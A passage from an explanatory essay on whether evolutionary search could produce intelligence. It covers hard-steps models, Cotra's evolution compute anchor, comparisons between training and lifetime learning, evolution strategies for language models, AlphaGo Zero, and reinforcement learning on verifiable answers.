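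Carter first proposed one or two hard steps because he expected the Earth to remain habitable for another 5 billion years. Later climate models shortened that to between 1 and 1.9 billion, so *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) raised the number of steps. If a planet is habitable for a total time T and there are n hard steps, the average time left after the last one is T ÷ (n + 1). For five steps and 5.5 billion years, that is about 0.9 billion years.

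Mills and colleagues list the five candidates that other researchers suggest most often: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. They arose about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap was only two or three times the shortest. This fits Carter's model, which predicts roughly even spacing.

The main reason for calling these events improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, whereas eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times. Mills and colleagues argue that an event can be unique without being improbable. For example, other lineages may have achieved the same thing and died out. A late event need not be unlikely either. Animals that need oxygen could not appear until the atmosphere contained enough of it, however easy they were to evolve. On this view, the Earth's surface became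 suitable for one kind of life after another, and humans arrived late because the conditions they needed came late. Carter found it hard to think of any reason for such a delay, and this is a reasonable candidate.

Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, but don't claim to have refuted it. If Carter is right, evolution's success was a fluke, and engineers who repeated the process might fail on almost every attempt. On the alternative account, much of the four billion years was a wait for changes in the air and oceans, and a computer doesn't need those changes.

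Even Carter's model gives engineers some reason for optimism, because it implies that several hard steps are unlikely to occur in quick succession. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has probably occurred in the roughly 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor.

### Intelligence in other animals

Selection effects hide how difficult an evolutionary step was only if human evolution required it. Human evolution did not require echolocation, for example. Suppose it initially seems equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Shulman and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to intelligent animals outside the human line.

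The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem to have a sense of number. Evolution on Earth therefore produced flexible problem-solving from very simple nervous systems several times.

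This evidence doesn't establish how likely the earliest and latest steps toward human intelligence were. Neurons evolved only once, before these lines separated, so their evolution could have taken extraordinary luck. The common ancestor might also have had some less visible feature that made later intelligence possible. Many kinds of eyes evolved separately, for example, but they all use a family of proteins that the common ancestor of those animals already had. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, and the brains of crows and octopuses may work in ways that don't extend that far, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to conversation. But humans may also have prevented another species from reaching that level, by driving other hominids extinct and occupying the niche of the dominant tool user.

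The animal evidence is strongest for the steps from the first nervous systems to the brain of a crow. This evidence is useful to engineers because they don't need to recreate the origin of life or of cells. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record should raise confidence that human-level AI is feasible, although under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) the record is still compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve.

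### The evolution anchor

Repeating evolution on a computer could take too much compute even if evolution was not lucky. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the amount in a forecast of when companies could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra called one estimate the evolution anchor. It counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, reproduces the calculation:

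1. The first animals with neurons lived about 600 million years ago, or very roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. About 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and the average one was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm.
3. A nematode's nervous system does the equivalent of about 10⁴ FLOP per second.
4. All nervous systems together therefore did 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP per second.
5. Over the whole period, this comes to 10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

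Leaving out larger animals makes little difference. Seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would add 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, less than the worms contribute. Cotra gave this anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast. It serves as a soft upper limit, assuming human methods are at least as efficient as natural selection.

The total depends heavily on how detailed the simulated neurons must be. Shulman and Bostrom had earlier assumed about 10²⁵ neurons in the world, a deliberately high figure that allows 10²⁴ for insects and the rest for other animals. They calculated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on the neuron model. Over the year, that is about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

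Cotra's calculation leaves out the animals' environment. Sempere points out that a program learning to play Go needs the state of the board as well as its own network, and that evolving animals would likewise need a simulated environment. How much this adds depends on the detail required. The video game Minecraft needs roughly 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, so running one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds would add only 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. One copy couldn't hold 10²¹ worms, but there is enough computation for many more copies. If the environment were given as much computation as the nervous systems, the total would only double, and each of the Earth's roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres would get about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. That is enough to run a separate copy of Minecraft for every 5-by-5-metre square.

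A world that had to be accurate down to its molecules would cost vastly more. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected this and other proposed corrections:

| Method | Estimate in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Cotra's original calculation | 10⁴¹ |
| Allow for the possibility that evolution on Earth was lucky | up to 10⁴⁷ |
| Simulate the whole Earth at the level of molecules | 10⁶⁰ |
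| Convert all the sunlight reaching Earth into computation, at the theoretical limit of efficiency | 10⁴⁵ |
| The same, at the efficiency of a human brain | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| The same, at the efficiency of a whole human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |

Ahuja and Schmidt prefer the last figure as an upper limit. However, the sunlight calculations estimate the most computing that organisms could have done, and simulating those organisms and their surroundings could take far more.

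There are also good reasons to think 10⁴¹ is too high. Natural selection does not select for intelligence as such. Large brains use a lot of energy and delay maturity, so selection often worked against them, and much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could avoid this waste and set a smooth series of intelligence tests, as Avida's designers did on a small scale with logic functions. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the estimate by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and found no basis for choosing between them. With that much uncertainty, the anchor can't show whether an artificial rerun is practical.

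Present training runs are far below it. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A discussion under *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, assuming chips with a combined capacity of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, running for three months at 40% of that capacity.

At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ FLOP per second, 10²⁷ FLOP corresponds to 100 seconds of animal evolution. The remaining gap is a factor of 10¹⁴. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Closing the gap at that rate would take another 20 years.

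Yet models trained with this much compute can already do work that takes a skilled person hours. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's central forecast of the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year and the actual figure was closer to 200%. The evolution anchor has been a poor guide to how much compute a language model needs to become useful, probably because training one is a different process from blind search. The anchor may still be a fair estimate for a blind search.

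### Which process machine learning resembles

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that training resembles a human lifetime more than it resembles evolution. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) He proposes a different set of correspondences:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Genome | Code that engineers write to build and train a system |
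| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained system |

Evolution does not appear in the table because engineers do its work, and they can use foresight.

Byrnes expects people to keep writing the learning algorithm themselves. He argues that automated search is best for programs that need little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that labels photographs. It can process thousands of images a second but has to capture what trucks, trees and everything else look like. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks in a single run, while the principles behind it, such as gradient descent, are few and simple. Byrnes also points out that the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but did not breed generations of flying machines, and that people designed all the well-known learning algorithms.

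GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is a partial counterexample to Byrnes's table, in which the ability to learn comes from the code. Through training, GPT-3 gained some ability to learn patterns from its input text, and no engineer wrote that ability into the code. Byrnes accepts this but doubts that it is the right kind of learning for general intelligence. A person working on a hard problem keeps changing what they know and uses what they learned earlier in the work, while GPT-3's parameters stay fixed as it answers.

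Critics can also object that a baby does not start from nothing. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* asks how much of intelligence comes from a brain's initial structure and learning rule, which evolution supplied, and how much from the learning itself. A neural network usually starts with random parameters, so its training may have to do some of what evolution did for the baby. According to the wiki page *Bio Anchors*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, places training somewhere between evolution and childhood.

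Compute gives a rough idea of where training falls between childhood and evolution. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds) does 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP equals a thousand such lifetimes but only a hundred-trillionth of the evolution anchor. By this measure training is much closer to childhood, as Byrnes's comparison suggests. However, the measure covers only the amount of calculation, and training still uses far more of it than a child needs.

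In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope made the related argument that the sudden rise in human abilities is poor evidence that AI systems will make a similar jump. Evolution shapes the brain's learning process and its sources of reward but does not write knowledge into the brain directly, and for most of natural history nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Pope argued that humans escaped this bottleneck but AI development never had it, since training adjusts a model's parameters directly and engineers can copy the result and continue from it. His argument is about how progress happens and leaves open whether an evolutionary search could produce intelligence.

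*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) draws the opposite practical lesson from the same division between evolution and lifetime learning. If evolution prepared the brain over nearly four billion years and a child then needs only a few years to learn, most of the computation behind human intelligence happened before birth. Hannun argues that researchers therefore invest too little in evolutionary methods. He also thinks that intelligence may be too complex to design by hand, and that researchers who follow trends can get stuck on a mediocre design, just as a search algorithm can. He expects automated search to replace hand-designed networks, a view close to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods using more compute tend to work best.

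Engineers who take this advice still have to decide where to begin. Hannun describes four starting points that build in progressively more human assumptions:

1. A simulated world in which even self-copying has to arise by itself.
2. An evolutionary algorithm that can change its own rules of mutation, development and selection.
3. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm, with those rules fixed.
4. Machine learning without an evolutionary stage.

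Starting at an earlier stage of natural history requires fewer assumptions that may be wrong, but wastes more compute on uninteresting behaviour. To balance the two, Hannun suggests adding the complexity of the organisms at each stage to the time evolution still needed to reach human intelligence, and starting where the sum is lowest. He roughly judges this to be around the first large multicellular organisms, which were still fairly simple but appeared not long before animals greatly diversified. He favours the self-changing algorithm as the closest match.

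Hannun admits that natural history offers only one example of human-like intelligence, and that evolutionary algorithms had brought limited gains in machine learning by 2021. Byrnes's point about computation is a serious difficulty for Hannun's proposal, because an evolutionary search has to let each learning algorithm learn before scoring it. A population of 1,000 candidates over 1,000 generations would need a million training runs, or 10³³ FLOP if each were as large as today's biggest. With small runs of 10²⁰ FLOP, the total would be only 10²⁶ FLOP, which a leading company could afford. Hannun's plan is therefore practical only if algorithms that do well in small tests also do well at full size.

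### Culture as a further loop

In a third process, besides genetic evolution and lifetime learning, people try a technique, see how it works, and teach the successful version to others, so the next generation starts from it. This loop has the variation, testing and memory that cumulative selection needs, but it is faster than genetic evolution. People can learn a useful idea from someone other than a parent, and it can spread to thousands of people within one lifetime. The variations are also often deliberate.

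The results can exceed what any participant understands. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Some Amazonian peoples make it safe with a procedure that takes several days and includes grating, washing and waiting. Because the poisoning is slow, someone who skipped steps might notice nothing for years, so a single person would be unlikely to work out the whole procedure. People preserve it by copying their elders.

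Culture also bears on Wallace's question of how natural selection could have given hunters the capacity for geometry. Selection only had to produce a brain that could learn from others and sometimes improve on what it learned, and people built up geometry afterwards. Culture also helps explain why human abilities could grow so quickly with little genetic change. Byrnes adds that the process might have been slow to start because early humans gained nothing by sharing ideas if nobody was listening, or by listening if nobody had ideas to share. AI developers don't face this obstacle, because they can train a system on what people have already written.

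If culture explains much of human ability, the evolution of the brain explains less of it. About 100 billion people have ever lived. At 10²⁴ FLOP each, all their thinking comes to roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, a millionth of the evolution anchor. That thinking produced writing, mathematics and science, although it depended on brains that evolution had already built. A language model trained on human text receives many of the results without repeating either the evolution or the thinking. Its abilities are therefore good evidence that machines can learn from culture, but much weaker evidence that a blind loop could produce the same abilities from scratch.

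## From self-play to language models trained by reinforcement, 2016 to 2026

### One backward pass against many trials

The evolution anchor is so large partly because natural selection gets very little information from each organism that lives or dies. Gradient descent gets much more from each trial, which is why engineers can train networks with billions of parameters in months.

Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate a gradient, starts from the error and works back through the network. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by a parameter w₁ and then multiplies the result by another parameter, w₂. If the input is 2, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 10, the loss is (6 − 10)² = 16. The backward pass then has four steps:

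1. Raising the output changes the loss at a rate of 2 × (6 − 10) = −8.
2. The value that w₂ multiplies is 2, so the gradient for w₂ is −8 × 2 = −16.
3. The gradient for that value itself is −8 × 3 = −24.
4. The input that w₁ multiplies is 2, so the gradient for w₁ is −24 × 2 = −48.

Steps 2 and 3 both reuse the −8, and step 4 reuses the −24. Because of this reuse, a backward pass takes only about twice as much calculation as a forward pass, however many parameters the network has. Changing the parameters one at a time would take seven billion runs for a model with seven billion parameters.

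Testing a random change to all the parameters at once takes little compute, but *Hyper-ES* (2026) points out that in billions of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the most useful one. With seven billion parameters, a typical random step moves only about 1/84,000 of its length along the useful direction, and half of these steps go the wrong way.

Computing a gradient requires an unbroken calculation from the parameters to the score. A game doesn't provide one, because a slightly different parameter usually leads to exactly the same move. Policy-gradient methods, which are standard in reinforcement learning, solve this by having the network give each action a probability and then drawing an action at random according to those probabilities. The program still finds good actions partly by chance, but when the outcome is good, backpropagation shows how to change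 every parameter to make the chosen actions more likely.

### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy randomises the parameters instead and needs no backward pass. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method at OpenAI:

1. Copy the network many times and add different random noise to the parameters of each copy.
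2. Let each copy play one episode, such as a game, and record its total score.
3. Average the noise, giving more weight to the noise of copies that scored higher, and move the original parameters in that direction.
4. Repeat from the new parameters.

This loop needed 3 to 10 times as much game data as A3C, a leading policy-gradient method, to match it on most Atari video games. It partly made up for that by using about a third as much computation for the same amount of data. It was also easy to run in parallel, because each machine could recreate the others' noise from shared random seeds and so had to send them only one number. With 1,440 parallel workers, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under 10 minutes.

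At first the method was unreliable because many of the altered networks took the same action whatever was on the screen, which made their scores uninformative. This was Minsky's mesa problem again, and the researchers solved it by redesigning the networks to be more sensitive to small differences in the image.

Those networks had at most a few million parameters, and researchers generally assumed that evolution strategies would fail on much larger ones. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the method to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They needed only 30 variants per round, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

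| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement-learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, November 2026) helped explain how 30 scores can guide billions of parameters. It found that for nearly all of the training, every one of the 30 variants was worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. In so many dimensions, all the random steps have almost the same length, so each variant loses about the same amount by moving away from a good position. The remaining differences in score still show which directions are better. If the parent scores 60 and two variants score 50 and 54, the update moves the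 parent away from the first variant and towards the second, even though both scored lower than the parent.

Under simplifying assumptions, Dailey and colleagues calculated how far each update moves:

- useful movement = α
- irrelevant movement ≈ α × √(d ÷ N)

Here α is the step size, d is the number of parameters and N is the number of variants. When d is 7 billion and N is 30, the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in a useful direction. Adding variants reduces the irrelevant movement but doesn't increase the useful movement, so the gain per round levels off at around 30 variants. The method works because a trained language model can change a great deal in irrelevant directions without performing much worse.

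The evolution strategy can progress even when every mutant is worse than its parent, because it combines the mutants into a new, untested model. Natural selection would keep the parent, so the strategy's success is weak evidence about what selection can do.

The method also depends on pretraining. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that the share of random changes that improve a language model on a given task rises with the model's size. They made 5,000 random changes to a pretrained model, kept the 50 best variants and combined their answers by vote. This usually matched or beat standard training, although some of the competing models answered only once, without a vote. In a smaller experiment with networks that predicted curves, random changes to an untrained network had almost no effect, while changes to one pretrained on many kinds of curve produced useful variants.

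Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains, then matched or exceeded them on most reasoning tasks by adding random numbers to the outputs of an unchanged model. They attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting. Under either explanation, the ability was already in or near the pretrained model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining itself requires large populations, so a small random search is enough only after gradient descent has done most of the training.

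### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had begun by learning to predict the moves of human experts. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random parameters and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its loop:

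1. A neural network looks at the board, gives each move a probability, and estimates who will win.
2. A tree search explores possible continuations 1,600 times before each move. At every branch it follows the move with the highest value of Q + c × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N), where Q is the move's average estimated result so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is how often the search has tried it, and c is a constant.
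3. The program plays a move that the search visited often.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
5. Gradient descent brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
6. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

Suppose the network gives move A 60% and move B 20%, but the search visits A 400 times and B 1,200 times. The training targets for that position are then 25% and 75%. The search usually plays slightly better than the network alone, so training on its results improves the network, which in turn makes the next search stronger. Samuel's checkers program used its look-ahead in a similar way.

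AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. This network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games and some handmade features.

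This is much better evidence for learning without examples than anything from the evolving programs of earlier decades. But the loop was not blind, since it used gradients, and people had supplied several other parts:

- the complete rules, so that the program could simulate any sequence of moves;
- an exact scoring method for finished games;
- a network design borrowed from image recognition and matched to the 19-by-19 board;
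- the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value;
- the tree search, with settings that an automatic procedure had tuned in earlier runs.

Some of these made a large difference. In the Elo rating system, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. A newer network design added more than 600 points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. Without tree search, the final network's rating was 3,055 instead of 5,185.

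The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that these parts amount to innate structure. People had built tree search into the program, which did not discover it from its games. Marcus expected more general intelligence to need more such structure, including ways to represent objects, places and causes. He was right about what AlphaGo Zero contained, but none of it was Go strategy, and much of it was not specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that a similar but more general program, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi as well.

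The need for a reliable evaluator may limit the method more than the need for innate structure does. A program can use the rules of Go to score any finished game correctly with almost no computation. Self-play also provides an opponent of about the right strength at every stage, which gives the learner the graded series of problems that Minsky thought any learning system would need. Few goals outside games come with either a quick, correct test of success or a graded series of problems.

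### The bitter lesson and "Reward is enough"

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers should build into AI systems only the general methods that let them discover things for themselves. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding into programs. This helped at first, but programs that relied on search and learning overtook theirs as computing became cheaper.

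The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere, such as into the design of the networks. Image-recognition networks owe much of their success to a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. AlphaGo Zero fits both accounts, because it became stronger when its designers removed human games and when they improved its network. Knowledge of good solutions therefore seems easier to do without than a good way of learning them, at least where it is easy to run many trials.

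David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021) and proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a single reward in a rich environment. To get as much food as possible, a squirrel needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, allow for the seasons and deal with rival squirrels. On this view, researchers need not design perception, memory and social skills separately, because an agent that pursues one goal well enough will acquire them all.

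Peter Vamplew and others objected in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that agents often have several conflicting aims, such as finding food and avoiding danger, and that a single number hides the trade-offs between them. Someone can combine the aims into one score, but the evaluator then contains that person's judgement. Silver and his co-authors also gave no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. Valiant's parity rules show that a score can favour exactly the right behaviour and still give no guidance towards it. The claim that reward is "enough" therefore describes what could happen with sufficient experience, and leaves open whether an agent could get that much in practice.

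### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, engineers give a pretrained language model problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics with known results or code with tests:

1. The model writes a group of different solutions to the same problem.
2. A checker gives 1 to each correct solution and 0 to the others.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average.
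4. Gradient descent makes the text of the better solutions more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

In the most common version, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), each solution gets an advantage of

A = (r − average r) ÷ (standard deviation of r),

where r is its score. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58.

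The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it worked solutions. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to reconsider its own reasoning, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an "aha moment". Other companies were developing similar reasoning models. Since such models appeared, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, have risen faster.

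### Information per episode

A pass-or-fail score tells the training program very little. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is at most 1 bit, however long the attempt was.

| Chance of success | Information per attempt | Chance that all 16 attempts in a group fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | about 0.002% |
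| 10% | 0.47 bits | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 98% |

The last column matters because a group in which every attempt fails teaches the model nothing. All the scores equal the average, so every advantage is 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problems a model most needs to learn from therefore give it no signal. Turing's pupil, who had to guess a poem with only blows for feedback, was in a similar position. The model also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds, since the scores are again all equal.

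Pretraining gives far more feedback than reinforcement learning, because every word of a text is the correct answer to a prediction. In reinforcement learning, a 10,000-word solution gets one verdict, which the training program has to spread over every word, including any useless ones. The result of an evenly matched game provides close to 1 bit of information, but AlphaGo Zero partly avoided this problem because its tree search gave the network a separate target for every position.

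Evolution strategies have the same difficulty with coarse scores. Cho and Han (2026) show in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that comparing two variants gives no signal when both answer the same number of questions correctly. How often such ties occur depends on the model's accuracy and the number of questions, and a finer score can reduce the number of variants needed by making ties rarer.

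A few bits can still greatly change a model's behaviour if it already has good options. Picking one of 1,000 known strategies takes about 10 bits, but writing a new strategy of even a few hundred words takes far more. Pass-or-fail training should therefore be better at selecting existing abilities than at creating new ones.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k with a large k shows which problems the model can solve at all. Suppose a base model, which has not yet had reinforcement learning, solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. On the two problems together, its pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from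 almost 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one widened the range of problems it could solve.

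Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results, since flawed reasoning can still lead to the right answer. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24. The problem can be much larger on harder questions. According to *Steepest Paths First* (2026), a base model answering without extended reasoning got 48% of 50 hard problems right at least once but produced valid reasoning for only 16%. When it was allowed to reason at length, its results over many attempts came close to the trained model's.

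The newest results mostly support Yue and colleagues. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the models they started from, all of which could already reason at length. Yang divided each gain in single-attempt accuracy into three parts:

- finishing, which means giving an answer before reaching the length limit;
- reliability, which means being right more often once finished;
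- reach, which means solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

Under tight length limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change, and the starting models closed most of that gap when the limits were raised. Where the limits were already long enough, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. The trained models had solved 144 physics problems that the starting models had not, but only 3.5% of these successes held up when Yang repeated the attempts or read the solutions.

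The changes can also be concentrated in a few places. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write AIME solutions, but used the trained model's first choice of token (a short piece of text) wherever the base model's was different. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, which had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. With 256 attempts, the base model with these token replacements solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so the replacements kept more of the base model's variety than training did.

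Other experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems its base model can't. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so that no model could have seen solutions in it. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each, and training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, which raised the model's success rate just above zero. After they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems for about 450 steps, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%. In Avida, populations likewise failed to evolve the hardest function unless simpler ones also earned rewards.

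A base model's training data usually contains so much text that nobody can tell whether an ability is new. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this by pretraining a small model only on rules for rewriting strings of letters. They then set it problems too long to solve one rule at a time within the length limit. On the 32 hardest problems, the base model failed in all 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

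Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, they could see how the model improved. It first got better at the individual rules, then discovered valid shortcuts that combined them, and reused those shortcuts. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a", so the model can go from "bae" to "a" in a single step. A simpler method trained the model only on its successful solutions, so the model also copied the invalid steps they contained. GRPO learned from failures as well, so it suppressed steps that were more common in failed attempts.

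These successes still depended on earlier training. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that new strategies appeared only when pretraining had organised the basic rules into useful sequences. In a different mathematical task, *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning taught a model to chain skills only if its earlier training had included some simple chains. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues added a teacher model's solutions for 20 problems at the edge of the learner's ability. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because the teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, the gain doesn't show what the loop could have found by itself.

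Part of the disagreement is over how many attempts should count when judging whether the base model "could already do it", since with enough attempts a language model would produce almost any text by chance. Gains in reliability also multiply across steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes all 20 about once in a million attempts, but at 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time. Greater reliability at each step can therefore make a model usable for a task it was previously useless for.

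The evidence suggests that most public training recipes mainly make a model's existing abilities more reliable, but that reinforcement learning can produce new ones when the model already has the component skills and some of its attempts score higher than others. Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, so they are weak evidence about the much larger runs at leading companies.

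### Learning from self-generated tasks and experience

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers still needs people to collect problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and others, 2025) removed that step by having one language model both set programming puzzles and solve them:

1. The model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program, rejects it if it fails, and records the output.
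3. The model tries to solve a puzzle with one piece missing. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. The computer checks the answer, and reinforcement learning improves the model both as a setter and as a solver.

If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the setter's reward is 1 − s, except that it is 0 when s is 0. A puzzle that the model solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75, while an impossible or trivial one earns nothing. This reward trains the setter to pose puzzles that the solver can still learn from, much as POET kept obstacle courses that were neither too easy nor too hard.

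This training used no human-written problems and raised average scores on coding and mathematics tests by 5.7 percentage points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The "zero" refers only to the problems, because every model, unlike AlphaGo Zero, had already learned from human text and code. The larger gains for larger models suggest that the loop works better when the model is already capable. A problem's difficulty is an imperfect guide to its usefulness, though, since the setter can earn a high reward for a pointlessly complicated program.

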